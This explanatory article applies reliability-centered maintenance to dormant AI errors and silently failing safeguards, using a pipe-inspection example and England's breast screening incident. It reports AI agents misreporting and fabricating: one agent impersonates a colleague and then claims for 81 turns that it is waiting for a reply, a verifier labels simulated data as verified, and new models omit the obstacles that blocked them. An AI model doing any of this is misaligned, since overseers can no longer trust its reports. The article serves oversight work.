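# Detecting AI failures whose harms surface long after the faulty output

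## What hidden failures are, in machines and in AI work

A hidden failure is a loss of function that nobody would notice in normal work until some further event requires that function. The standard example is a smoke alarm with a dead battery, which the people in the house discover only when there is a fire. Maintenance engineers have dealt with such failures since at least the 1970s, mostly in aircraft and industrial plants, using methods from a discipline called reliability-centered maintenance (RCM).

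AI systems now do a good deal of work in which mistakes can stay hidden in a similar way. A model that sorts inspection reports can make an error with no visible effect that day or that year, and the checks around the model can stop working without anyone noticing. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that many of the most consequential failures of deployed AI are quiet. These failures look like ordinary operation, build up over time, and weaken the people and institutions that would otherwise have caught them. The paper is a perspective piece that offers a framework and recommendations but does not estimate how common such failures are. RCM offers more definite tools, with a test for whether a failure is hidden and arithmetic for how often to look for it. But engineers developed both for machines. Published attempts to apply the arithmetic to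 AI safeguards are hard to find, and it may not carry over.

### One missed defect, from report to leak

Suppose a company runs a network of pipes and tanks, and its inspectors write a report on every piece of equipment they inspect. An AI reads the reports and should open a follow-up order for any defect that needs one. The order sends out a repair crew. An automatic cross-check compares reports with orders and should flag any defect report that has no order. An engineer also rereads doubtful cases.

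| Quantity (all invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Inspection reports the AI reads | 20,000 a year |
| Reports that describe a defect needing follow-up | 200 a year |
| Defect reports for which the AI opens no order | 10 a year |
| Time from a missed defect to a leak | 3 years on average, exponential distribution |
| Time until the cross-check silently stops working | 2 years on average |

The AI misses 5 percent of the defects, but only one report in 2,000 contains a miss, so someone who checked 100 reports at random would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing even one. Because the time until a leak follows an exponential distribution, a missed defect that has not yet leaked is as likely to leak in the coming month as a new one, however long it has been there. Half of the missed defects leak within about two years and one month, and 19 percent have still not leaked after five years.

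Take a single case. In March an inspector writes that a pipe has rusted at one of its supports and lost part of its wall thickness. The AI files the report as needing no action. That is the faulty output, and from then on the company has a dormant error: a faulty output already in use whose harm has not yet appeared. Two winters later a pressure surge, which a sound pipe would have withstood, splits the thin wall. The surge is the triggering event and the leak is the harm. A shift worker sees the puddle and shuts the line. The latency of the error is the whole stretch from the filing of the report to the moment the worker sees the puddle. (In the example people notice a leak on the day it starts, so the average latency is also 3 years.)

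Someone still has to trace the leak to its source, and this can easily fail. The obvious explanation is corrosion, and a crew that replaces the pipe and writes that on the job sheet has done its work properly. To learn that the AI played any part, someone has to dig out the old inspection report, find the defect described there and look for the order that should have followed. If nobody does this, the company can have a leak every few months and record no AI errors.

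### Three things that can go wrong quietly

The missing order is a finished output. Nothing in the system need be broken in the mechanical sense, and the same AI may handle the next report correctly. Such errors can also persist inside an AI system. Kasneci and Kasneci describe agents with persistent memory that store a wrong or malicious item from one conversation and reuse it in later sessions as established knowledge. The original exchange is long over by the time the stored item affects an action.

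For the pipe to leak, the cross-check had to fail as well. Suppose a software update changed the format of the order numbers, and the cross-check has matched nothing and flagged nothing since. The cross-check is a safeguard, meaning any check, monitor, reviewer or alarm that should catch another part's error. Unlike the missed order, this failure lasts, and the cross-check will let through every error it was meant to catch until somebody repairs it.

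The engineer is a harder case, because a human control can weaken gradually. In the first month the engineer rereads each doubtful report with care. After a year in which the AI was nearly always right, the engineer skims the reports but still signs the form, and no one can name a date when the review stopped. Kasneci and Kasneci call this process "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. They add that severe failures may be too rare to close the gap. The pipe example is worse, because the leaks come years after the review and the engineer gets almost no feedback. They also say that human review can continue in name while the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it. This is plausible, and they cite studies in which people accept incorrect AI recommendations, but they do not measure how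 fast a reviewer declines.

These failures are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. An evaluator can test the cross-check and repair it. For the engineer, the remedy is to notice the decline while the review is still good enough. Someone has to find and open the missed order, which no test of the equipment will do.

### Reliability-centered maintenance

RCM takes its name from *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report that the US Department of Defense sponsored as a guide for many types of military equipment. Nowlan and Heap set out to determine which scheduled tasks an item needs, if any, and how often. They allow only four kinds of task. Mechanics can inspect an item for a potential failure, which is a detectable sign that a loss of function is approaching. They can rework the item or discard it before it passes a maximum age. They can also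 inspect it for failures that have already occurred without the operating crew noticing.

Reworking or discarding parts at a fixed age makes sense for parts that wear out, but fewer do than one might expect. In Reliabilityweb's *Maintenance Management*, John Moubray, who spent years applying RCM in industry, cites studies of civil aircraft in which only 11 percent of items became more likely to fail late in life. A software cross-check doesn't physically wear out either. AI safeguards therefore depend mostly on the two inspection tasks. Looking for early signs of decline suits the engineer's review, and looking for failures that have already happened suits the cross-check.

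A test of whether something still works is usually called a failure-finding test. Moubray uses the example of a fire alarm to distinguish these tests from the familiar types of maintenance. People set off the alarm from time to time to find out whether it still works, not to look for signs of wear, overhaul it or repair it.

### Deciding whether a failure is hidden

Only hidden failures need such tests, so the distinction between hidden and evident failures matters. *The Naval Aviation Reliability-Centered Maintenance Process* (2016), from the US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), defines a functional failure as an item's inability to perform a specific function within specified limits. The failure is evident if the operating crew would notice it "on its own, under normal circumstances", without another failure or event revealing it and without any action outside their normal duties. If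 someone has to remove a panel to see it, the failure is hidden.

Some functions stay idle until what NAVAIR calls a demand event. NAVAIR's examples include ejection seats. If the crew has no indication beforehand that the seat will not fire, the failure is hidden. An effective built-in test that alerts the crew would make the same failure evident.

At the pipe company, if the AI stops reading reports altogether, unread reports pile up and someone complains within hours, so the failure is evident. If the cross-check stops, its list of flags is empty, but the list is also empty in a good month. With ten misses a year spread at random, about four months in ten would contain no miss at all. Six months without a flag would be stronger evidence of a failure, since a working cross-check would go that long without one less than 1 percent of the time. But someone has to be counting, and even then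 the AI may have improved. Under NAVAIR's test, the failure is hidden unless checking the count is part of someone's normal duties. If the engineer has to check it every Monday, the failure becomes evident, though only after a few months.

Whether a failure is hidden depends on how people use a part, as well as on the part itself. Moubray illustrates this with two identical pumps, one running and the other on standby. When the running pump fails, the operators notice and switch over. When the standby pump fails, perhaps because someone took a piece out of it for another job, they are unlikely to know until the running pump fails too. He suggests running the standby pump from time to time to check that it works. By the same reasoning, the same AI model could need one maintenance policy where it reads the reports and another where it checks a colleague's reading.

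Failure records can also mislead. NAVAIR notes that idle items look more reliable than they are, because a failure during the idle period may be discovered only when someone activates the item. Similarly, a company that had never tested its cross-check could honestly report that the check had never failed.

"Dormant error" is a better name than "hidden failure" for a single wrong output from an AI that otherwise works, such as the missed follow-up order. The missed order also meets the literal definition of a hidden failure, because the AI did not do what it should have done and nobody could tell. But RCM schedules work on items that will keep failing until someone repairs them, and a single wrong output does not fit that description.

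### The smoke alarm and its arithmetic

For a smoke alarm, the demand, meaning the event the safeguard is there to respond to, is a fire. In RCM, a fire that occurs while the alarm is dead is a multiple failure. The damage requires both, because a working alarm would wake the household and a dead alarm does no harm if there is never a fire. NAVAIR therefore has analysts judge the failure of a protective device as though the demand had already happened, so they treat the effect of a dead fire extinguisher on an aircraft as the loss of the aircraft.

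Unavailability is the share of time during which the safeguard would fail if a demand came. Suppose an alarm is dead 10 percent of the time, and a fire starts in the house once in 50 years. If the two have nothing to do with each other, then

multiple failures per year = demands per year × unavailability = 1/50 × 0.1 = 1/500,

or one in 500 years. An electrical fault that starts the fire and also cuts power to the alarm would make the true figure worse.

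Moubray's main point is that people can change this risk, though industry used to put such accidents down to bad luck or assume that only new hardware would help. If the household presses the test button more often, the alarm spends less time dead. Testing cannot reduce the risk to zero, so somebody has to decide what level is acceptable. He complains on Reliabilityweb that getting senior people to accept this is among the biggest challenges in the profession.

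For the cross-check, a demand is a defect report for which the AI has opened no order, and there are ten a year. If the cross-check were unavailable 10 percent of the time, it would let through one missed defect a year, not counting any the engineer might catch. Without tests or repairs, and with an average life of 2 years and failures equally likely at any time, the probability that the cross-check has stopped is 39 percent after one year, 78 percent after three and 92 percent after five. Regular tests keep unavailability down, and the company can calculate how often to run them from the failure rate, the demand rate and the number of misses it will tolerate.

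A fire exposes a dead smoke alarm immediately, and RCM relies on such a second event to make a hidden failure evident. A missed defect doesn't expose a dead cross-check in the same way, because no flag appears and the plant keeps running. The company's first clue is a leak, which helps only if someone traces it back to the missed defect. If all ten misses a year get through, there is an even chance that the first leak comes within about eight months, and by then six or seven missed defects are already in the plant.

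### How common hidden failures are

People in maintenance tend to quote Moubray's figure for how many failures are hidden. When engineers properly analyze a modern, complex industrial system, he writes, it is not unusual to find that up to 40 percent of failure modes (the ways things can fail) are hidden. About 80 percent of those need failure-finding tests, which therefore make up as much as a third of all the scheduled tasks the analysis produces.

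Moubray's figure of up to 40 percent is a practitioner's estimate. His paper draws on ten years of work at more than 500 industrial sites in 27 countries, but it gives no counts by site and does not explain how he arrived at the percentage. The figure is also a maximum, not an average. Efficient Plant's *Failure Finding* (1998) gives the same figure in nearly the same words, so it hardly counts as a second source. Because the estimate describes factories, it would be a mistake to apply it to AI systems, which have a different mix of parts and checks.

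His findings on how companies maintained their protective devices may be more useful to an evaluator. He found that most traditional maintenance programs covered fewer than a third of the devices, usually at the wrong intervals. Staff knew about another third but ignored them, and often nobody knew about the rest. These fractions are also rough, but the last one suggests listing the existing safeguards before calculating anything.

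### What a repair leaves behind

A new battery completely restores a dead smoke alarm. If there was no fire during the weeks it was dead, the failure did no harm and the household has nothing more to fix.

Repairing the cross-check restores protection in the same way, but only for new reports. Each month it was not working left an average of 0.8 missed defects in the plant, and they remain after the repair. Fixing the AI has the same limit. Suppose the cross-check is out of action for a year, the engineer catches nothing, and the company then installs a model that never misses a defect. By then ten orders are missing, and on average 1.5 of those defects have leaked. The new model reads only new reports, so about five of the other 8.5 will still leak over the next three years.

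A torque wrench that reads wrong is a better comparison here than the alarm. Recalibrating the wrench does not tighten the bolts it left loose, so someone has to go back to them. In the same way, the company has to find its old outputs and correct them. If it kept the reports, its job is easier than the mechanic's, because it can run the repaired cross-check over all of them with little effort. It needs to go back only as far as the last successful test, because the cross-check was working that day and the defects it failed to flag came in afterwards.

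## Listing the functions whose failure nobody would notice

Before the pipe company can decide how often to test its cross-check, someone has to list the cross-check among the things that can stop working unnoticed. RCM analysts make this list with a worksheet. In NAVAIR's process, they record each function, the ways it can fail, the effects and the means of detection before choosing maintenance tasks. An evaluator of AI work can follow much the same order.

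### The worksheet

1. Write down what each part has to do, and how well. "Monitors follow-up orders" is too vague, because nobody could say when the cross-check had failed at it. "Flags every defect report that still has no order after seven days" is a standard that the cross-check either meets or doesn't.
2. List the ways to lose the function. The cross-check can crash. It can also run every night and match nothing, or run on the reports from only half the sites. Each of these gets its own row, because the later answers may differ.
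3. Ask whether anyone would notice the loss by itself in the course of normal work. The people who do the work usually know this better than the people who designed the system. They should be able to name who would notice, what that person would see and how soon. If they can only answer that somebody would surely spot it, the analyst should write "no".
4. Name the event that would expose the loss. For most safeguards this is a demand. For the cross-check it is the leak that may follow years later.
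5. Judge the consequence of the loss and the demand together, not of the loss alone.
6. Choose a task. A condition check suits a function that declines slowly enough for someone to see the signs and act. A failure-finding test suits one that stops without warning. If neither would keep the risk tolerable, the company has to redesign something. It can decide to do nothing only where safety is not at stake and a check would cost more than the failure.

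NAVAIR's manual has headings for the last two outcomes as well, "Other Action Warranted" and "No PM" (no preventive maintenance).

A first worksheet for the pipe company might look like this. The standards are invented, like the other numbers in the example.

| Function and standard | A way to lose it | Would anyone notice in normal work? | What would expose it | Consequence of both together | Task |
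|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI reads every report within a day | The AI service goes down | Yes, unread reports pile up within hours | Nothing more is needed | A day's delay | None |
| Every site's reports reach the AI | One site's upload stops | No, the other sites' reports keep coming | A leak at that site | A leak with no order and no flag | Redesign: match reports against the inspection schedule |
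| The AI recognizes at least 95 percent of defects | A new model version misses twice as many | No | More flags or, if the cross-check is down too, leaks | 20 missed defects a year instead of 10 | Failure-finding test after each update, on last year's 200 defect reports |
| Every recognized defect has an order with the repair crew within seven days | The order system rejects an order that the AI has recorded as sent | No | A pressure surge in the unrepaired pipe | A leak | Redesign: look for the order in the order system, not in the AI's record |
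| The cross-check flags every defect report with no order after seven days | The format of the order numbers changes | No | A leak that someone traces to a missing order | Ten missed defects a year stay in the plant | Failure-finding test |
| Someone answers every flag within seven days | Flags go to the mailbox of a person who has left | No | A leak, as above | As above | Redesign: send unanswered flags to a second person |
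| The engineer catches misreadings among the doubtful cases | The engineer skims and signs | No | A leak from a case the engineer signed off | A missed defect with a signature on it | Condition check |
| The monthly summary gives correct totals | The software counts one category twice | No | The yearly budget review | Some money in the wrong place | None, if a check costs more than the error |

A complete stop is often easier to notice than a partial one. If one site's upload fails, perhaps because a password has expired, the AI still has the other sites' reports to read. The cross-check misses the gap because it only compares orders with reports that have arrived. Only someone who knows which inspections were due that month can see that a site is missing.

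The engineer's row depends on who picks the doubtful cases. If the AI picks them, the engineer sees only the reports that the AI flagged as doubtful. The engineer never sees a report that the AI misread with confidence, so careful reading can't catch that error. The company should therefore not count the engineer as a second safeguard against every missed defect.

The table doesn't list the ten defects a year that the AI already misses as a failure, because a standard of 95 percent allows them. An analyst who only filled in the worksheet would have a good list of safeguards to test but no information about the missed orders already in the files.

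### Why a missing action is harder to find than a wrong one

Most checks of AI work start from something the AI produced. An auditor at the pipe company might reread all the follow-up orders from the past year. Suppose 200 orders were needed and the AI opened only 190 of them, with no needless ones. All 190 could be correct, and the auditor would then report a perfect score because the review doesn't include the ten missing orders.

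The auditor could check the 19,810 reports that the AI filed as needing no action, which include ten missed defects. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read about 5,100 reports chosen at random, more than a quarter of them.

Using a list of the orders that should exist takes much less work, but the list has to come from somewhere other than the AI. Suppose the cross-check looked for an order wherever the AI had labeled a report "defect". It would catch an order that got lost on the way to the repair crew, but it would miss the rusted pipe from the first section, because the AI had labeled that report "no action". The calculations in the first section assumed that the cross-check identifies defect reports without using the AI's labels.

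One possibility is a box on the inspection form, which the inspector ticks when a defect needs follow-up. The AI still reads the text to decide what kind of repair to order and how soon, but it doesn't fill in the box and cannot change it. If inspectors forget to tick the box on 2 percent of defect reports, independently of the AI's misses, a defect escapes both checks about once in five years (200 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.2 a year). The true rate is probably higher, because a hurried inspector is more likely both to forget the box and to write a report that the AI misreads.

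### Matching expected actions against actual ones

Accountants call this kind of comparison reconciliation. The company compares its list of expected orders with the list of orders that exist and looks into every difference.

Comparing totals is not enough, because a duplicate order can hide a missing one. Suppose that in March inspectors tick the box on 17 reports and the order system also shows 17 new orders. When someone matches them by report number, 15 reports have one order each, one report has two, and the report on the rusted pipe has none. So every order needs to carry the number of the report it came from, and the company has to check both for reports without orders and for orders without reports, which are also a sign that something has gone wrong.

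The comparison also needs a deadline, because an order that is two days late looks the same as one that will never come. With a limit of seven days, the cross-check can flag an order as missing on the eighth. If the company sets no limit, staff can always say that the order is on its way.

Reconciliation is a safeguard that can itself fail silently, but a few design choices make this less likely. Suppose the cross-check stopped working when the order numbers changed because the programmers had written it to skip any record it could not read. If they had written it to flag every report for which it found no matching order, the same change would have produced about four flags a week. The staff were used to fewer than one a month, so somebody would have complained quickly. It also helps if the cross-check prints how many reports it compared. Staff could then distinguish "17 reports compared,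 none without an order" from "0 reports compared, none without an order", which means that nothing was checked.

The same comparison works further up and down the chain. Inspections can be checked against the equipment register, reports against inspections, orders against reports, and repairs against orders. A tank missing from the register will be missing from all of these comparisons. To find it, someone has to compare the register with a source outside the chain, such as the purchase records, or walk around the site.

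### Missed invitations in English breast screening

England's breast screening programme ran into most of these problems without any modern AI. It invites women to a mammogram every three years, from about age 50 to about 70. On 2 May 2018 the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not received their final invitation between 2009 and early 2018, and blamed a computer algorithm. The National Audit Office (2019) reported that the estimate fell to 174,000 in June and later to 122,000. In December the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), which Hunt had commissioned, concluded that only about 5,000 of the 122,000 had missed an invitation they should have had.

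The first estimate was too high partly because it included women who had moved or died. The drop from 122,000 to 5,000 occurred because the programme had never defined "70". Its software used calendar years, so a woman received her last invitation in the year she turned 68, 69 or 70, depending on when the screening unit visited her area. In November 2013 a new service specification required units to keep inviting women every 36 months "until they reach the age of 71". The Review found no sign that anyone had meant to change the policy, and nobody changed the software.

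For example, a woman born in December 1944 and screened in March 2012, at 67, would have been due for her next screening in March 2015. She was still 70 then, so under the specification she should have been invited, but the software left her out because she would turn 71 later that year. About 117,000 of the 122,000 women were in a similar position, having received their last invitation in the year they turned 68.

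Official accounts describe this differently. Public Health England, which handled quality assurance and some of the software for the programme, describes a system failure that affected more than 120,000 women in its *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018), and gives the mismatch between the two definitions of age as the principal cause. The Review puts more weight on how the programme had always worked, and considers the sentence in the specification a mistake. The Review seems to have the better argument, since the agency also found no evidence of an intended change in policy. The worksheet begins with the standard because the same invitation records give 5,000 omissions under one standard and 122,000 under the other. Using a cut-off date chosen for illustration, the Review estimates that about 129,000 of the 196,000 women who received letters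 about the incident should not have been told that they might have missed a screening.

The 5,000 real omissions had more ordinary causes. Staff had to type the same selection criteria into two separate systems and sometimes made mistakes. Units also fell behind, and at any given time at least one in five was missing the 36-month interval. If a woman was due for her last screening at 70 and the unit came late, she could pass the age limit first, and the software would drop her from the list without anyone deciding to exclude her. Scotland's programme checked its own records after the English announcement and found 1,762 women who had missed their final invitation because of similar accumulated delays.

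English units did have a form of reconciliation. Most had to run a monthly "failsafe" report, which listed women who were about to go more than 36 months without an invitation. But staff set the report's age limits themselves, so a unit with the wrong idea of the upper limit could carry the same mistake into the check. Public Health England also found that the code for AgeX, a research trial, stopped the failsafe systems from ensuring that every woman received an invitation in the three years before she turned 71. The programme had hosted the trial since 2009 to test screening at older and younger ages in 67 of the 80 local services. The trial's code had a different purpose but disrupted a safeguard, much as the format change disabled the pipe company's cross-check.

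People outside the programme's management were not much help in finding the problem. In a survey for the Review, only 14 percent of 2,496 women said they had realized before the publicity that an invitation had not come, and only a quarter of those had raised it with anyone. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the result isn't surprising, as many people would not know when to expect a letter that comes every three years and then stops. The official statistics didn't help much either, because the share of eligible women screened was published without an exact definition of who was eligible, and the women aged 70 were too small a group to make much difference to the annual totals.

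The problem came to light by way of a check on something else. In 2016 a new computer system let Public Health England see for the first time, across the whole country, the ages at which women were receiving invitations. Before that the records sat in 82 separate databases. In March 2017 one screening unit noticed that the software was going by year of birth and asked the supplier to correct it. The supplier looked into it and replied that the software was doing what it had been set up to do, which was true. Late that year the agency requested data on nine units, to confirm that they had stopped inviting women who were too young. The data showed something odd at the other end of the age range, and in January 2018 the agency declared an incident. (The Review dates the request to December 2017, and the agency dates it to October.)

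The supplier's answer in March 2017 shows testers of AI systems that software can pass a test against its specification even when the people who rely on it expect something else. Nobody compared the invitations women received with those promised in the 2013 document until the agency had data on the whole country.

### Faults that agents carry through a long task

AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal, can lose track of what they should be doing within a single job. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. For each run, they noted where the fault first entered, how it spread and whether anything in the record contradicted it.

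The first case comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Each report was accurate in a sense, and someone who read only the reports would have thought that a colleague was slow to reply. The message log would have shown that the agent never sent the question to the real Alex Turner.

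In the 88 runs from the larger of Wang and colleagues' two collections, the fault entered at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. The median distance from fault to symptom was 67 percent of the run. In steps, the median distance was 5.5 and the longest was 126. They count the final wrong answer or the end of the run as the symptom, so the distance is bound to be long when a fault enters early, and the 67 percent figure adds only limited information.

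In 72 percent of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. Usually the agents never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

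These percentages probably overstate how often agents ignore such evidence, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had noticed the contradiction and corrected the error, the run might well have succeeded and been left out. Both collections also date from 2025, so the agents are older than the current models. The researchers had an AI model, Claude, read and label the runs, and have not yet checked how far human readers would agree with it. They did compare its choice of starting point with the step that human annotators had earlier marked as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 59 percent of the 88 runs, although they mark slightly different things.

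Even so, the study gives a reason to include a row about answering flags in the pipe company's worksheet. Somebody or something flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and no response in any run fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. A flag that leads to the wrong repair barely helps the company, so that row should require a correct order, not just a reply.

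Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have reached each error. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents had not used could have reached the error in 74 percent of the runs, and fixing the terms of the task at the start could have done so in 67 percent. These are judgments about the records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Still, the second result fits the argument for an independent list. In some runs the managing agent garbled the task when it passed it on, and the others then solved and verified the wrong problem. A verifier has a chance of catching this only if it starts from the original request instead of the manager's version.

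One finding does not depend on the AI's labels. A text search of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge in 26 of them. In 25 of these, the program around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Without this fallback, the missing answer would have made the crash an evident failure rather than a hidden one.

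Software can easily record an AI failure as a normal result by accident. At the pipe company, the AI service might time out on a long report, and the surrounding software might fill the empty field with its default value, "no action". The inspector's report would then look like any other that the AI had read and found harmless. The company can prevent this by having the software record "not read" instead and keep the report on somebody's list until the AI or a person has read it. For every step the AI performs, an analyst filling in the worksheet should ask what the software records when the AI returns nothing.

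### Obstacles that the AI leaves out

An AI can also finish a job without reporting that something got in its way. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. But they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. One page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is titled "Blocker Deception", which seems to refer to the same behavior. Whether or not the model means to deceive, the person who reads its report has no reason to ask about the missing file.

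Suppose an inspector reports on a pipe and puts the wall-thickness readings in an attached spreadsheet that won't open. The AI reads the covering page, finds no defect there and files the report as needing no action. If it mentions that the spreadsheet wouldn't open, someone can send a new copy. Otherwise the error lies dormant, because the filing looks the same as a correct one for a sound pipe.

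The company could require the AI to fill in a line for each attachment with the lowest reading it found, so that a missing reading would show as a blank. But the AI may invent a reading. In a quarter of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original fault was a fabrication, such as a lookup that an agent had never performed. It is safer to compare the attachments listed in the report with the file server's log, which the AI doesn't write and which records the files it opened and any errors.

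OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. It would be sensible for companies that use other software to write similar instructions. Each such instruction then needs its own row in the worksheet, because if someone later deletes it from the prompt, the AI's reports will read as smoothly as before. The company will find out only if it tests for the deletion, for example with a seeded error such as a report whose attachment is known to be broken.

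## Setting how often to test a safeguard

The pipe company's worksheet lists a failure-finding test for the cross-check but gives no frequency. The simplest formulas for calculating one assume that a safeguard is equally likely to fail at any time and that its failures are independent of the demands on it. They also assume that every test of a failed safeguard finds the failure and that somebody repairs it at once.

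### From the test interval to unavailability

Let T be the time between tests and M the safeguard's mean time between failures, both in years. On the day of a successful test, the company knows that the cross-check works. The probability that it has stopped working t years later is 1 − e^(−t/M), which is close to t/M when t is much smaller than M. If M is 2 years, the probability is about 5 percent after 0.1 years and about 10 percent after 0.2 years.

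Unavailability, U, is the average of this probability over the whole interval. Engineers also call it the average probability of failure on demand, and Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive it as an integral:

U = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−t/M)) dt = 1 − (M/T) × (1 − e^(−T/M)) ≈ T/(2M)

The approximation T/(2M) can also be derived without the integral. The cross-check fails in about T/M of the intervals. A failure is as likely to come early in an interval as late, so on average the cross-check is not working for half of the interval in which it fails. The fraction of time it is not working is therefore about half of T/M. *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)* (Golay, 2005) gives the example of a component that fails once in 10,000 hours on average and is tested every 1,000 hours, so its unavailability is 5 percent.

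Turned around, the formula gives the interval:

T = 2 × U × M

If the company wants the cross-check to be out of action no more than 5 percent of the time, it should test every 2 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.2 years, or 73 days. The exact formula gives an unavailability of 4.8 percent at that interval, so the approximation slightly overestimates it. The overestimate grows with the interval. For a test every four years, the approximation gives 100 percent and the exact formula gives 57 percent.

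Repairs also cause downtime, but people know about it. If each repair takes a week, the cross-check is out of service for about one week in two years, or 1 percent of the time. The company can run the repaired cross-check on that week's reports.

### Adding the demands

A manager can't judge whether 5 percent is acceptable without knowing what gets through in that time. Let D be the mean time between demands and A the shortest mean time between multiple failures that the company will tolerate. Multiple failures happen U/D times a year. Setting this equal to 1/A gives U = D/A, and putting that into the formula for the interval gives

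T = 2 × M × D / A

The RCM Handbook's *Failure Finding Intervals* lists this as the formula for a single protected function with no backup. The AI misses ten defects a year, so D is 0.1 years. If the company accepts one missed defect getting past the cross-check every two years, then T = 2 × 2 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.2 years, and U is 5 percent again. If it accepts only one every ten years, it has to test the cross-check every 15 days.

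The interval also depends on the AI. If a new model version misses 20 defects a year instead of 10, D falls to 0.05 years and the company has to test the cross-check every 37 days, even though the cross-check hasn't changed. The people who maintain a safeguard therefore need to know when the system it checks changes. If one cross-check covers several AI systems, the defects they miss add up, which also shortens the interval.

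A second, separate cross-check would allow a much longer interval. If the two never fail for the same reason, the probability that both have stopped by time t is about (t/M)², which averages (T/M)²/3 over an interval. This gives T = M × √(3 × D/A), or about nine months in the example. Golay also shows that testing two such safeguards alternately is better than testing them on the same day. At the same nine-month interval, this would lower the share of time when neither works from about 5 percent to about 3 percent.

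A company will round the calculated interval to one that people can remember. Bentley's *Calculating a Failure-Finding Interval for an RCM2 Analysis*, a help page for maintenance software, describes a calculator that picks the longest standard interval that doesn't exceed the calculated one. By that rule, 73 days would become two months.

### Letting costs decide

Sometimes nobody will name a tolerable number of misses, or the harm is only money. The company can then look for the interval with the lowest total cost. With a cost C_test for each test and C_miss for each multiple failure,

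cost per year = C_test/T + C_miss × T/(2 × M × D)

Testing less often lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2 × M × D × C_test/C_miss)

Suppose a test costs $200 and a missed defect eventually costs $20,000, a ratio of 1 to 100. Then T = √(2 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.063 years, or about 23 days. The table compares this interval with others, using the exact formula for unavailability.

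| Time between tests | Unavailability | Missed defects let through per year | Tests and misses, cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.5% | 0.05 | $11,400 |
| 23 days | 1.6% | 0.16 | $6,300 |
| 73 days | 4.8% | 0.48 | $10,700 |
| 6 months | 11.5% | 1.2 | $23,400 |
| 1 year | 21.3% | 2.1 | $42,800 |

Testing every week costs about as much as testing every 73 days, but most of the money goes to tests in the first case and to leaks in the second. The formula is usable even with rough guesses because the total cost changes slowly near the minimum. If the company misjudges the cost of a leak by a factor of four, its interval will be off by a factor of two, but its total cost will be only about a quarter higher than necessary. Where a leak could injure someone, the company should set the tolerable rate first and use the cost formula only to decide whether to test more often than that rate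 requires.

Published cost models are usually more detailed than the one above. Ahmadi and Ghodrati (2013), in *Optimum Failure Finding Inspection During Extended Operation Life*, also multiply the cost of an accident by the demand rate and the expected downtime, but add the cost of repairs and of production lost during tests. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives an explicit solution for losses proportional to how long a failure goes undetected. This solution fits a dead cross-check that lets through ten defects a year. Cohen, Hassidim and colleagues (2014), in *Probe Scheduling for Efficient Detection of Silent Failures*, address the same choice in computer networks, weighing the overhead of sending test packets against the cost of detecting faults later.

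Leaks occur three years after the missed defect on average, so an accountant might discount their cost. A discount rate of 5 percent a year lowers the expected cost of a future leak by 13 percent, which lengthens the best interval between tests only slightly, from 23 to 25 days.

Very frequent tests can do harm if the safeguard has to stop working during each one. Golay derives the interval that gives the lowest unavailability as √(2 × M × downtime per test). For a component that is out of service for about 26 hours per test, counting occasional repairs, he gets about 716 hours, or a month. *Numerical Analysis of System Availability and of Parameter Estimation Methods* (Howard and Kaufman, 1963) had found that the readiness of the US Air Force's Atlas missiles also peaked at some interval between checkouts. If each test switched off the cross-check for an hour, the best interval would be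 about eight days. But defect reports can wait an hour, so the company can avoid this problem by queuing them during the test for the cross-check to read afterwards.

### The Navy's arithmetic

NAVAIR calculates the interval differently. Analysts multiply the probability that the safeguard fails within a period t by the probability that a demand comes within the same period. They also set an acceptable mean time between multiple failures, and try values of t in a spreadsheet until the two sides match:

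(1 − e^(−t/M)) × (1 − e^(−t/D)) = 1 − e^(−t/A)

A house, for example, has a fire once in 50 years and a smoke alarm that lasts 10 years on average. The household will accept a fire with a dead alarm once in 500 years. The RCM formula gives a test every two years (2 × 10 × 50 / 500), while the Navy's equation gives a test every 13 months or so. The Navy's interval is shorter because its equation multiplies the probabilities of the two events, which also counts harmless cases in which the fire came first, while the alarm still worked, and the alarm failed later in the same period. When both events are rare, these cases make up half of the total, so the Navy's interval is about half as long, which is a reasonable margin of safety for an aircraft.

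For the cross-check, the equation has no solution. The cross-check fails once in two years on average, and the company accepts one multiple failure in two years, so M and A are equal. The right-hand side then equals the first factor on the left. The second factor is always below 1, so the product stays below the limit for every t. An analyst who took this literally would conclude that the company never needs to test.

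The conclusion is wrong because the product gives the probability of at least one multiple failure, not how many there are. An ejection seat can have only one, but a cross-check that has not worked for a year has let through about ten missed defects, and the company cares about all of them. NAVAIR warns analysts not to use a formula unless they understand its derivation and assumptions.

### When demands pass silently

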